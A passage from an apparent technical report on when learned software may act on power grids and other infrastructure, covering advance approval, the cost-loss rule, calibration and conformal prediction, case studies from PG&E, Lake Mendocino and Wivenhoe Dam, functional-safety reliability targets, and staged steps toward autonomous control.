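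The barrier closes every year, but the tests are six years apart. A component that fails just after a test could stay broken for most of that time unless monitoring or other maintenance reveals it. Our rule's monthly simulation would find a dead signal much sooner.

### Can a learned controller have advance approval?

Reviewers of a remedial action scheme can read its trigger, such as "if this line opens, disconnect that generator". Nobody can reduce a neural network that weighs thousands of readings to a sentence like that, so reviewers can't check its trigger by reading it.

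The Maeslant barrier's trigger is harder to read than its one-line threshold suggests, because the prediction compared with that threshold comes from a large simulation. An operator could replace the simulation with a learned forecast without changing the threshold, the sequence or the reopening condition. Reviewers would judge the forecast by its track record and read the rest as before. This seems the easiest way to extend advance approval to machine learning.

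Advance approval is harder when the model also chooses the action. The company can then set a list of permitted actions and let the model choose among them. There is some precedent for this. Google's cooling system chose its settings within limits set by operators, and Malik's best grid controller picked from a predefined set of changes.

Since reviewers can't know when the model will choose an action, every action on the menu has to be tolerable even at the wrong moment. PRC-012-2's test for false action works well here because it doesn't depend on why the scheme misfired. An unneeded 20 MW cut at the second wind farm could go on our menu. The same cut at the first wind farm adds 6 MW to the neighbouring line, so it would need a readable condition, such as the neighbouring line carrying less than 60 MW.

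Actions that are harmless alone may be harmful in combination. With five wind farms and three sizes of cut, the model has 16 choices at each step, including doing nothing, so three steps allow 4,096 sequences. If each N-1 study takes three seconds, as on the 300-bus test grid, checking the final state of every sequence takes about three and a half hours for one starting state of the grid. Ten steps allow more than a trillion sequences. The rule should therefore limit how many actions the model can take before a dispatcher or a simpler controller must review the situation.

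A menu doesn't help if the model does nothing when it should act. To apply the single-failure requirement, reviewers could treat the whole model as one component that may fail. The grid would then have to survive without it, so a simple rule such as our 81 MW trigger would have to stay armed as a backup. The model can act earlier or find a cheaper cut, but the company can't rely on it to prevent the overload.

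A menu of approved actions would be too weak a limit for the Maeslant barrier, because it would contain only closing and opening, and either can cause a flood at the wrong time. A learned model could perhaps be allowed to request an extra closure but not to cancel one that BOS has ordered. That would reduce missed closures but increase false ones, and high river flow would still need its own rule.

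Retraining is also hard to approve in advance, because PRC-012-2 generally treats a change to a scheme's logic as a functional modification that requires a new review. Retraining changes a model's logic even if its menu stays the same. A company that retrains every month would be several versions ahead by the end of a four-month review. The company could freeze the model between reviews. Otherwise, the reviewers would have to approve a menu and a backup rule that keep the grid safe whatever any version of the model chooses, including versions not yet trained.

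## When is an uncertain prediction good enough to act on?

So far, the forecast for our line has been a single number, 78 MW at 2:20. A more useful forecast would give a probability, such as a 20% chance that the line will overload. Whether 20% is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Since a missed overload would do far more harm than an unnecessary curtailment, the dispatcher should act even when the chance of an overload is well below 50%.

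### The cost-loss rule

Suppose acting costs C, and prevents a loss of L if the event would otherwise have happened. The event has probability p. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or:

act if p > C / L

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses this rule to judge forecasts and traces it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

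In our line example, which uses invented prices, turning down 27 MW of wind for an hour at €100 per megawatt-hour costs €2,700. If losing the line would cost €54,000, the threshold is €2,700 / €54,000, or 5%. L includes only the loss the action prevents, so if turning down the wind works only 80% of the time, L falls to €43,200 and the threshold rises to about 6%.

The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions. A company that couldn't survive a single large loss has reason to act at a lower probability.

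A smaller action can have a lower threshold. Suppose a 9 MW cut costs €900 and prevents half of the expected loss, because it is enough for mild overloads but not for severe ones.

| Choice | Extra cost | Extra loss avoided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 MW instead of nothing | €900 | €27,000 | 3.3% |
| 27 MW instead of nothing | €2,700 | €54,000 | 5% |
| 27 MW instead of 9 MW | €1,800 | €27,000 | 6.7% |

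The dispatcher should do nothing below 3.3%, cut 9 MW between 3.3% and 6.7%, and cut 27 MW above that. The 9 MW cut has a lower threshold only because it provides half the benefit of the 27 MW cut for a third of the cost. If it prevented a fifth of the loss, its threshold would be 8.3%.

Being able to reverse the action also lowers the threshold. Suppose the dispatcher can restore the wind farm after 20 minutes if the wind drops and the danger passes. A false action then costs €900 instead of €2,700. A needed action still costs €2,700 but saves €54,000, a net gain of €51,300. Acting is worthwhile if p × 51,300 is greater than (1 − p) × 900, which is true when p is above 1.7%.

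### What is the forecast worth?

A forecast is useful only if acting on it beats the best policy that doesn't use a forecast. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) compares its forecasts with the cheaper of always acting and never acting.

Suppose our line would overload on 20 of 1,000 summer afternoons. Never acting costs an average of €1,080 an afternoon, and always acting costs €2,700. Acting on a perfect forecast would cost an average of €54, because the dispatcher would curtail on just those 20 afternoons.

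For a real forecast, *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which predicts extreme rain, uses this formula:

average cost = ((hits + false alarms) × C + misses × L) / number of cases

If the forecast catches 16 of the 20 overloads and raises 30 false alarms, the average cost is €340. Compared with the best simple policy, this saves 72% as much as a perfect forecast would, even though most of the alarms are false.

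The same forecast may be worthless to someone with a different cost-loss ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability. For unusually high or low values one day ahead, the single forecast had positive value only at ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. Our dispatcher's ratio of 0.05 is just outside the single forecast's range. A yes-or-no forecast doesn't help someone who wants to act on a 5% chance. For wind speed, both had only a small value, and only for the first few days.

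### Most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose an overload occurs in 1 of every 1,000 periods, and an alarm detects 99% of overloads but also sounds in 1% of periods without an overload. In 100,000 periods, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 overloads. But it also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 periods without an overload, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

A second alarm with the same error rates may help a lot or very little.

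| Evidence | Real overloads | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 98 | 500 | 16% |

The alarm's detection rate is 99 times its false-alarm rate, so one alarm multiplies the odds of an overload by 99. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 99 again, but one that repeats half of the first's false alarms multiplies them by only about two. Forecasting models often share errors, so an operator shouldn't rely on the 91% figure, which assumes independence, without counting how often the models were wrong together in past cases.

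How likely an overload was before the alarm matters just as much. If, during storms, overloads happen in one of every ten periods, a single alarm is right about 92% of the time, provided storms don't also cause more false alarms.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify acting. For our line, 9% is above the 5% threshold, so the dispatcher should curtail after a single alarm. An action that costs half the loss it prevents has a threshold of 50% and would need two independent alarms.

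### Is another check worth the wait?

Curtailing immediately after one alarm costs €2,700. If there is time, the dispatcher can instead wait for the second alarm and curtail only if it sounds. If the alarms are independent, this reduces the average cost to about €315, including the cost of the rare overload that the second alarm misses.

If waiting makes the order too late, the line may be lost. The check is worth the delay if the chance of being too late is below about 50%. If the second alarm repeats half of the first's false alarms, waiting saves only about €1,180, and that limit drops to about 25%.

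A check that can't change the decision isn't worth any delay. Suppose the chance of an overload is 60%, and a reassuring result would only lower it to 15%. The dispatcher would still curtail at 15%, so the check should run after the order goes out, when its result could help the dispatcher decide whether to reverse the order.

### Is a 10% forecast really 10%?

The cost-loss rule works only if the probabilities are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes users who take a forecast "at face value". Given a 10% chance of rain, all such users whose cost-loss ratio is below 10% act. If a badly calibrated model gives a 3% chance to overloads that happen 8% of the time, our dispatcher will fail to act when acting would be cheaper.

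Engineers can check calibration by collecting past forecasts of about 5% and counting how many of the events happened. This takes many cases when the probabilities are low. If 10 of 200 such forecasts came true, the observed rate is exactly 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%.

A well-calibrated forecast can be useless. A model that gives a 2% chance of an overload every afternoon is perfectly calibrated if overloads happen on 2% of afternoons, but it doesn't help the dispatcher choose which afternoons to act on.

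### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a limit on its next one, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. For our line it could work like this:

1. Collect 99 past cases that the model didn't train on.
2. For each, subtract the forecast from the actual flow.
3. Sort these errors and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 7 MW.
4. Add 7 MW to each new forecast to get an upper bound.

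The next flow has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its bound, because the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. With a 5% threshold and a 70 MW limit, the dispatcher would curtail whenever the forecast is above 63 MW.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) notes that using the same margin for every forecast often leaves it too small for hard cases and too large for easy ones. If the flow exceeds our bound on 2% of ordinary days and 32% of stormy ones, and a tenth of days are stormy, the average is still 5%.

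#### Why a distribution shift breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that this condition is hard to verify and often untrue in practice.

If stormy days became three times as common, our average error rate would rise from 5% to 11%, even if the model's error rate on each kind of day stayed the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this kind of failure, where hard cases become more frequent. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found with medical images that either new inputs or a new mix of outcomes can cause it. It suggests collecting new calibration data for each new setting, but there may be very little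 to collect for a rare storm.

A system can also cause the shift by acting. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating a controller's safety margins changes its behavior, and therefore the errors it will encounter. On our line, errors recorded before the software could curtail wind farms may not be representative of errors after it starts doing so. Audited Selective Verification avoids this problem by drawing a new sample for each proposed action.

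### When the model doesn't recognise the conditions

A model may give a confident answer in conditions unlike those it was trained on. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied models before and after the changes that COVID-19 caused. In the worst failures, the models became more confident even though they were wrong. Low stated uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that current conditions resemble the training data.

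Separate software can compare new inputs with the training data, but this may not show how serious the problem is. In eight supply-chain tasks, the standard tests detected a shift every time, but the size they measured was almost unrelated to how badly the guarantee failed (a correlation of at most 0.19). A better warning sign was how much a model depended on its most important input, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the severity of the failure across 16 tasks. The sample was small and included no data from a control room, but an operator could easily check whether a forecast relies mostly on one meter.

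If conditions look unfamiliar, the software can abstain (give no forecast). The line could still overload, so doing nothing is still a choice. The company should decide beforehand what to do after an abstention, using the same threshold. Doing nothing is reasonable on a calm afternoon, when overloads happen 0.1% of the time, but the default should be to curtail on a stormy afternoon, when they happen 10% of the time.

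An abstention is also evidence, because models tend to abstain in unusual weather. If overloads followed 3 of the last 40 abstentions, that 7.5% rate is above our threshold, although 40 cases are too few to be sure. When the evidence is this limited, a small reversible cut is often a sensible default. Asking the dispatcher is another, but only if there is time left to decide.

### Cutting the power before a fire starts

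Power lines can start wildfires in dry, windy weather, so Californian utilities sometimes switch them off in advance. On 17 May 2026, PG&E, which supplies much of northern and central California, cut power to 4,583 customers in 15 counties.

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) explains how the company decides whether to shut off power. The company first looks for minimum fire conditions, including sustained winds above 19 miles per hour and relative humidity below 30%. It then considers a shutoff if any one of several further criteria applies. One combines the probability that a line will start a fire with the probability that the fire will become catastrophic. Another relies on simulated fires and can justify a shutoff even if a line failure is unlikely.

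Before the final decision, PG&E uses a tool that divides the harm a fire could do by the harm of the outage. All 31 circuits had a ratio above one, which supports a shutoff. This test resembles the cost-loss rule, since p × L / C is greater than one whenever p is greater than C / L. But the inputs PG&E lists are simulated fires, customer numbers and outage times, not the probability that a line will start a fire. If the tool leaves out that probability, a ratio above one means only that a fire would be worse than an outage, and the case for the shutoff depends on the earlier criteria.

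The meteorologist in charge may also recommend a shutoff when the tool's results favour leaving the power on. PG&E allows this because the simulations cover only eight hours and can greatly understate the damage. An officer makes the final decision.

Afterwards, patrols found three cases of wind damage, including a broken crossarm and a broken insulator, and one hazard, a balloon on a line. They found no problems on at least 27 of the 31 circuits. With a low threshold for acting, most precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, so this doesn't show that the shutoff was a mistake. The four problems also might not all have caused fires if the power had stayed on.

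Much of the benefit came from cutting power to fewer customers. PG&E estimates that measures such as switching and backup generation kept the power on for about 32,276 customers, seven times as many as lost it. Crews had to inspect the lines before restoring power, so it returned an average of about three hours after the weather cleared.

PG&E also had to decide how long to wait. It spotted the risk on 13 May. It normally switches from forecasts to live observations 12 hours before a planned shutoff. Waiting lets it predict the affected area more accurately but leaves less time to warn people. The company notified 7,440 customers and later told 2,802 of them that it had cancelled their outage, while another 24 customers lost power without notice.

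Redrawing a risk map can affect how many people lose power as much as the weather does. Southern California Edison's safety outages affected nearly 526,000 customers in the first seven months of 2025, compared with about 137,000 in all of 2024, according to LAist (2025). The number rose partly because Edison had redrawn its risk maps and added 130,000 customers. More plant growth after two wet years also increased the danger.

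### Keeping water in Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, stores water for dry summers and holds back floods in winter. Its old rules required operators to keep part of it empty during the winter, whatever the forecast. In a dry year they released water to make room for storms that never came.

Operators can instead keep some of that water until a forecast justifies releasing it. They can put off this irreversible release as long as they can still empty the space before a storm. The area's largest storms come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can often see crossing the Pacific days ahead.

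*Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) reports on two years of trials. The first year was fairly wet. The second was the third driest in 127 years, and the reservoir held 19% more water at the end of that winter than it would have under the old rules, a gain of over 11,000 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres).

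They also simulated four forecast-based rules using data from 1985 to 2017 and eight artificial floods of a size expected once in 200 or 500 years. The simplest rule works as follows:

- Normally, operators may store an extra 11,000 acre-feet.
- If the forecast inflow for the next five days is above 15,000 acre-feet, they return to the old limit.
- If it is above 20,000, they lower the reservoir to 10,000 acre-feet below the old limit.
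- They go back to a higher level only when the forecast has fallen 3,000 acre-feet below the trigger, so that small changes don't make them switch back and forth.

This rule raised the typical amount of water stored on 10 May by 18%. The committee preferred a more complex rule that uses a range of 15-day forecasts, which raised that amount by 20%. Under the more complex rule, expected flood damage fell slightly, from $15.2 million to $14.9 million a year. The evidence about extreme floods comes only from simulations, since none happened during the two trial years.

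The Army Corps of Engineers, which owns Coyote Valley Dam, adopted a revised manual in October 2025. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that the manual permits up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra storage when forecasts indicate that this is safe, and that nearly 30,000 acre-feet of water were saved over the previous three years.

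Russian River Flood Control's *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* explains that the proposal for the manual used a single five-day forecast rather than the range of forecasts the committee preferred. Operators still see the range because Sonoma Water, the local water agency, runs an ensemble tool every day. Sonoma Water recommends releases, and the Corps makes the decision.

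National policy is more cautious. Under a 2016 regulation, the Corps may use forecasts for planning but should base releases on observed conditions as far as practicable, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026).

### Wivenhoe Dam and the 2011 Brisbane flood

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, stores drinking water and holds back floods. In January 2011 its operators had to decide whether to release water before heavy rain arrived. They kept releases low for several days, then had to release a great deal of water on 11 January to protect the dam. Large parts of Brisbane and Ipswich flooded.

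About 6,500 people and businesses joined a lawsuit arguing that the engineers should have made room in the dam earlier. The New South Wales Court of Appeal's judgment, *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), gives the rainfall forecasts. The last column adds up the court's daily rainfall figures for three areas around and above the dam.

| Forecast available on | Forecast for four days | Rain over about the same four days |
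|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 75–150 mm | 76–91 mm |
| 6 January | 50–125 mm | 196–329 mm |
| 7 January | 50–150 mm | 273–394 mm |
| 8 January | 100–300 mm | 263–488 mm |

The forecast on 4 January was about right, but those on 6 and 7 January were far too low. Even on 9 January, the one-day forecast was 40 to 60 mm, but 124 to 210 mm fell. The engineers also needed to know where the rain would land, because about half of the river's catchment is below the dam. Rain there raises the river in Brisbane, which makes releases from the dam more dangerous.

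The forecasts gave ranges without probabilities, so the engineers couldn't have applied the cost-loss rule directly. But the costs were very unequal. On 9 January they were holding releases to about 1,400 cubic metres per second, partly to keep two bridges open. If closing those bridges would have cost a hundredth of the flood damage that larger releases could prevent, a 1% chance of preventing that damage would have justified the closures. However, a large early release could also have made the flood worse if most of the rain had fallen downstream.

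#### What the courts decided

In 2019 the trial judge found the engineers negligent and assigned half the liability to Seqwater, the dam's owner. The rest went to the state of Queensland and SunWater, a state-owned company that employed the senior engineer. The state and SunWater later settled for A$440 million, according to Lawyerly.

Seqwater won its appeal in September 2021. The New South Wales Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the dam's manual required engineers to use rainfall forecasts, including four-day forecasts, and not only rain that had already fallen, but it disagreed on two other points.

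The judges' first disagreement was about how the engineers should predict the water level. The predicted level determined the strategy. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring the engineers to assume that they would release no water (this report's do-nothing forecast), which made the predicted level higher and called for larger releases sooner. The appeal court held that the engineers could take their planned releases into account (the action forecast).

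The second was the legal standard in section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, which makes a public authority liable only if its act was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The appeal court thought one engineer should have changed strategy earlier on 9 January, but held that waiting for a meeting that afternoon didn't breach this standard.

The court also warned against hindsight. Better decisions might have spared many buildings, but the city would still have flooded. Damage there begins at a flow of about 4,000 cubic metres per second, and the actual peak was about 10,700. In two simulations by the plaintiffs' expert, earlier releases would have lowered the peak to about 8,300, and even without any water from the dam it would have been about 5,800.

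InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reported that in April 2022 Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal. This settled Seqwater's liability, but it doesn't show that the engineers chose the best releases, because a decision can be lawful even if it is worse than the one the cost-loss rule would recommend.

### Can one ratio cover losses to different people?

The cost-loss rule adds up everyone's losses, but the people harmed by an action are often not those who benefit. PG&E's shutoff in May cut off 232 customers in a programme for people with medical needs, to protect others whose homes might have burned. At Wivenhoe, closing bridges would have isolated rural communities for the sake of people in the city. Critics can fairly object that a small total loss may hide a severe loss for a few people, and that any exchange rate between deaths, hours without power and dollars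 involves a value judgement.

One reply is that a utility's decisions imply a ratio even if it refuses to choose one. If it cuts the power at a 2% risk of a fire, but not at 1%, it is treating the fire as between 50 and 100 times as bad as the outage. Writing the number down at least lets the people affected dispute it.

The ratio can also give some losses more weight. PG&E's tool converts deaths, outage minutes and dollars into one score, and counts an outage as worse for customers who are at greater risk from it. This answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Giving batteries to people who rely on medical equipment may help more than weighting, because it reduces the harm an outage causes.

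Another approach is to rank the aims. Wivenhoe's manual put the safety of the dam first, then the city, then the bridges. This avoids putting a price on a closed bridge. But if engineers applied the ranking literally, even a tiny risk to the city would justify closing every bridge, so they would still have to decide how large a risk to act on.

At Lake Mendocino, Jasperse and colleagues compared the rules on 16 measures, including flood damage, water supply, fish habitat and access to a campground. Comparing each measure separately works well when one option is better on nearly all of them. It also reveals losses that a total would hide. Under the preferred rule, expected damage fell overall but rose in the town of Cloverdale from $703,000 to $705,600 a year, and visitors would lose access to the campground more often. The separate figures don't determine whether those losses are acceptable,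 but they show whom to ask or compensate.

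## How much confirmation is enough, and when may it be reduced?

The cost-loss rule helps a dispatcher decide about one forecast. A company that gives software lasting authority also has to decide how often the whole arrangement may fail, and what evidence would show that it stays within that limit. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants and nuclear reactors have worked on this for decades, in a field called functional safety.

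### From a tolerable risk to a target

Take the automatic cut in wind power that protects our line when the neighbouring line fails. Suppose the town has a chemical plant that could release toxic gas if it lost both lines, and the authorities will tolerate such a disaster once in 100,000 years. Suppose also that the grid needs the automatic cut once in 50 years. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. The target is then:

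allowed failure probability = tolerable disasters per year / demands per year

This gives (1/100,000) / (1/50), or 0.0005, so the cut may fail at most 5 times in 10,000 demands. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, and this one falls in level 3.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures on demand | Demands without failure that show the upper limit with 95% confidence |
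|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These bands apply to functions that act no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard instead sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

The target is only as accurate as the two numbers used to calculate it. If the grid needed the cut once in ten years, the target would be 1 in 10,000, on the border of level 4. Companies often buy predictive software to run lines closer to their limits, which could make emergencies more frequent and the target stricter.

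The calculation covers only missed actions. An unnecessary cut doesn't release any gas, so the company has to set a separate limit for false actions.

### How the target shapes the equipment

A relay can break without anyone noticing until it has to act. On average, a hidden fault arises halfway between two tests, so for a single device:

probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden faults per year × years between tests / 2

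A relay that develops a hidden fault once in 100 years, and that technicians test every year, fails on 0.5% of demands. This failure rate puts it in level 2 and is ten times our target of 0.05%. Testing the relay every five weeks would just meet the target.

The company could instead install a second relay and let either one make the cut. If a tenth of the faults come from shared causes and both relays are tested yearly, the chance that both fail when needed is about 0.053%, which is still slightly too high. Nearly all of that chance comes from the shared faults. Testing both relays every six months halves it to about 0.026%.

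IEC 61508 also sets a minimum amount of redundancy. Under one of its methods, a complex device can be used without a backup up to level 2 if 90% to 99% of its failures are harmless or detected by the device itself. For such devices, level 3 requires a design that still works after one fault, and level 4 requires one that still works after two.

The target applies to everything between the measurement and the action. If the cut depends on a forecast that misses 5% of overloads, it can't do better than level 1, however good the relays are. The company could add the simple 81 MW trigger as a second layer. If the trigger failed on 1% of the overloads that the forecast missed, the two together would fail on 0.05% of all overloads. But if both layers read the same meters, the trigger could fail much more often on the overloads that the forecast missed.

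When nobody can show that one piece of software is reliable enough, the usual solution is to add layers of protection. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection.

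### Why a clean record rarely proves the figure

To have 95% confidence that we meet our target of 0.0005, we need 5,990 demands without a failure. At one real demand every 50 years, that would take about 300,000 years. If the cut failed once, we would need about 9,500 demands.

Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for software that has run for a time t₀ without failing, when we know nothing else about it:

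chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

One clean year gives an even chance of a second, and a 9% chance of ten more.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In tests of one command and control system, the total testing time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones may rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

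A developer's good reputation doesn't remove the uncertainty either. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and we had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that the next system fails is still about 8%.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a much stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000.

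Their paper also describes an exception that applies to some infrastructure. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't easily run it much faster than in real life. But if a system makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 1.3 years. Our target is far looser and requires 5,990 simulated emergencies, which would take five hours at three seconds each.

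Butler and Finelli warned that this is optimistic, because slower systems usually do more computing per decision, and someone also has to determine whether each answer was right. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at safety integrity level 4, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### Simulation, separate tests and safety cases

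In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the first of these papers, which they had written, and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then concerns the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides if each answer was right.

Even a modest doubt can outweigh thousands of tests. In an example from Strigini (2025), there is 90% confidence that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but otherwise it might fail once in 100. Its overall chance of failure is about 1 in 1,000 per mission. For our cut, suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits something that makes the cut fail on one demand in 20. The overall probability of failure per demand then rises from 0.0005 to about 0.003, which is only level 2.

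The simulated emergencies also have to resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions. Simulating 60 slight variations of each of 100 storms provides much less evidence than simulating 6,000 separate storms.

Testing the layers separately takes fewer cases. It takes 59 clean cases to show that one layer fails on less than 5% of demands and 299 to show that another fails on less than 1%, for a total of 358 instead of 5,990. However, engineers can multiply the two limits only if the layers fail independently. To check that directly, they would have to run the 5,990-case test on both layers together.

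A safety case is a written argument that combines several kinds of evidence for a specific claim, such as that the cut fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two "legs": evidence of excellent development, and independent checking that includes statistical tests.

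Two lines of argument support a stronger claim than one, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) expected the improvement to be modest. In 2011 they added that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what following its recommended practices for a safety integrity level proves about a system's reliability. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that even a thorough assessment may be wrong. The advantage of a structured case is probably that reviewers can find the assumption everything else depends on and try to disprove it.

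The limit on what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit from their work. Engineers may be able to show a figure of 0.0005 for a short rule that reviewers can read, but not for a neural network with thousands of inputs.

### Grading actions by their consequences

Most actions on a grid can't cause a disaster and don't need a target this strict. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) suggest grading each use of AI by the harm it could do. Their criteria include the size and length of an outage, danger to life, damage to equipment, cost, and whether staff could still understand the system. They apply these criteria to ten kinds of attack or corruption, such as false sensor data, and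 also grade the harm from not using AI.

| Use | Harm if the AI goes wrong | Harm from doing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

The last column is useful because refusing to use AI also has risks. For finding faults, those risks may be greater than the risks of using it. Stewart and colleagues assigned the grades by judgement, without including probabilities, and they warn that a use with moderate consequences at one utility may have serious consequences at another.

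These grades describe whole applications. To choose the checks for a single action, a company also needs to consider whether it can reverse the action and how much time it has. The next table applies all three tests to actions that Stewart and colleagues don't grade, so its entries are illustrative.

| | Adjusting a voltage setting | Switching a line | Cutting power to a district |
|---|---|---|---|
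| Harm if wrong | Slightly high or low voltage | Overloads elsewhere, perhaps a blackout | Thousands of homes without power, with danger to some people |
| Reversal | A minute or so | Quick, unless other lines have disconnected | Hours, and some harm is permanent |
| Time available | Minutes | Usually minutes | Hours before a fire, seconds if the grid is collapsing |
| Reasonable checks | Plausible reading, fixed limits, automatic reversal | Confirmed measurements, N-1 study, recheck, dispatcher's approval | Separate evidence and senior approval, or a tested rule with advance approval |

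Suppose software adjusts a transformer's voltage in steps of about 1%. It could act alone as long as the result stays within 5% of normal, then read the meter and reverse the step if the voltage is wrong. A second forecasting model would add little, because a mistake would do little harm and would soon show on the meter. But if one bad reading could make the software adjust 200 transformers, the company should assess the combined effect of all 200 steps. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses among the risks of AI on the grid.

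The right grade for switching a line depends on the state of the grid. An action that may be harmless at three in the morning could overload the neighbouring line on a windy afternoon. The company should therefore use the grade for the worst conditions in which the software is allowed to act. It could reduce the checks by restricting those conditions. For example, the software could switch the line alone if an N-1 study shows that every other line would stay below half its limit, and ask the dispatcher otherwise.

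If the reason for cutting power to a district is a fire risk tomorrow, there is time to get a second forecast and have a senior person decide. If the grid's frequency is collapsing, only a rule approved in advance is fast enough. The possible harm is just as great, so that rule needs enough testing and redundancy to meet a target like the one for our cut. A learned model seems a poor choice for this decision because it is hard to test to that standard.

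A company can reduce the checks it makes just before the system acts if a mistake would be small and easy to reverse, or if engineers have already done equivalent checks.

### Five steps towards acting alone

Stewart and colleagues recommend running new software in "shadow mode" for some months, then letting it recommend actions for people to approve, and automating specific functions only after it has met clear criteria. For software that curtails wind power on our line, the full process might look like this.

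| Step | Evidence for moving on | What sends the software back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Low error rates on cases outside the training data, with storms counted separately | The software saw data that wasn't available at the time |
| Silent running beside dispatchers | A year of live forecasts with errors close to those in the replay | Late or missing data, or clearly more errors than in the replay |
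| Advice | Cuts have the predicted effect, and dispatchers stop bad orders planted in training | A dangerous recommendation, or approvals too fast to be real checks |
| Action within narrow limits, such as 10 MW at one wind farm by day | Every action stays within its limits, and the fallback works in tests | A broken limit, or an effect that differs from the prediction by more than 2 MW |
| Wider limits, relaxed one at a time | A new record under each new limit | The same failures, or conditions outside the record |

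Each step can reveal something the previous one couldn't. Replay shows how the forecasts would have performed, but recorded data can't show how the grid would have responded to the software's orders. Silent running exposes the software to the delays and broken feeds of a live control room. Engineers can compare the predicted effect of an action with the real one only when a dispatcher carries out the software's advice.

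The company should write down the reasons for going back before the first step, because after ten good months, staff will find it easy to explain away a bad week. How far the software goes back can depend on the problem. A late data feed might send it back to silent running for a month, while a dangerous order might require a new replay.

#### Counting the right successes

Stewart and colleagues suggest, as an example of a criterion for automation, that the recommendations prove correct 99% of the time. That could be far too weak. If an overload occurs in one of every 1,000 periods, software that never recommends anything is right 99.9% of the time. Even if the 99% referred only to real emergencies, a 1% failure rate would be 20 times our target.

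The record therefore has to include separate counts of false and missed actions. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records that show only whether the software failed can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

They describe a more useful record for a driverless car's safety monitor, one that stores the software version, inputs and conditions for each decision. Assessors later decide whether the monitor should have intervened. If it did intervene, they must estimate what would otherwise have happened, as reviewers do after a curtailment. For our line, the company would need to save the readings and forecast behind every order, and also save them when the software did nothing.

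#### How far ahead a record reaches

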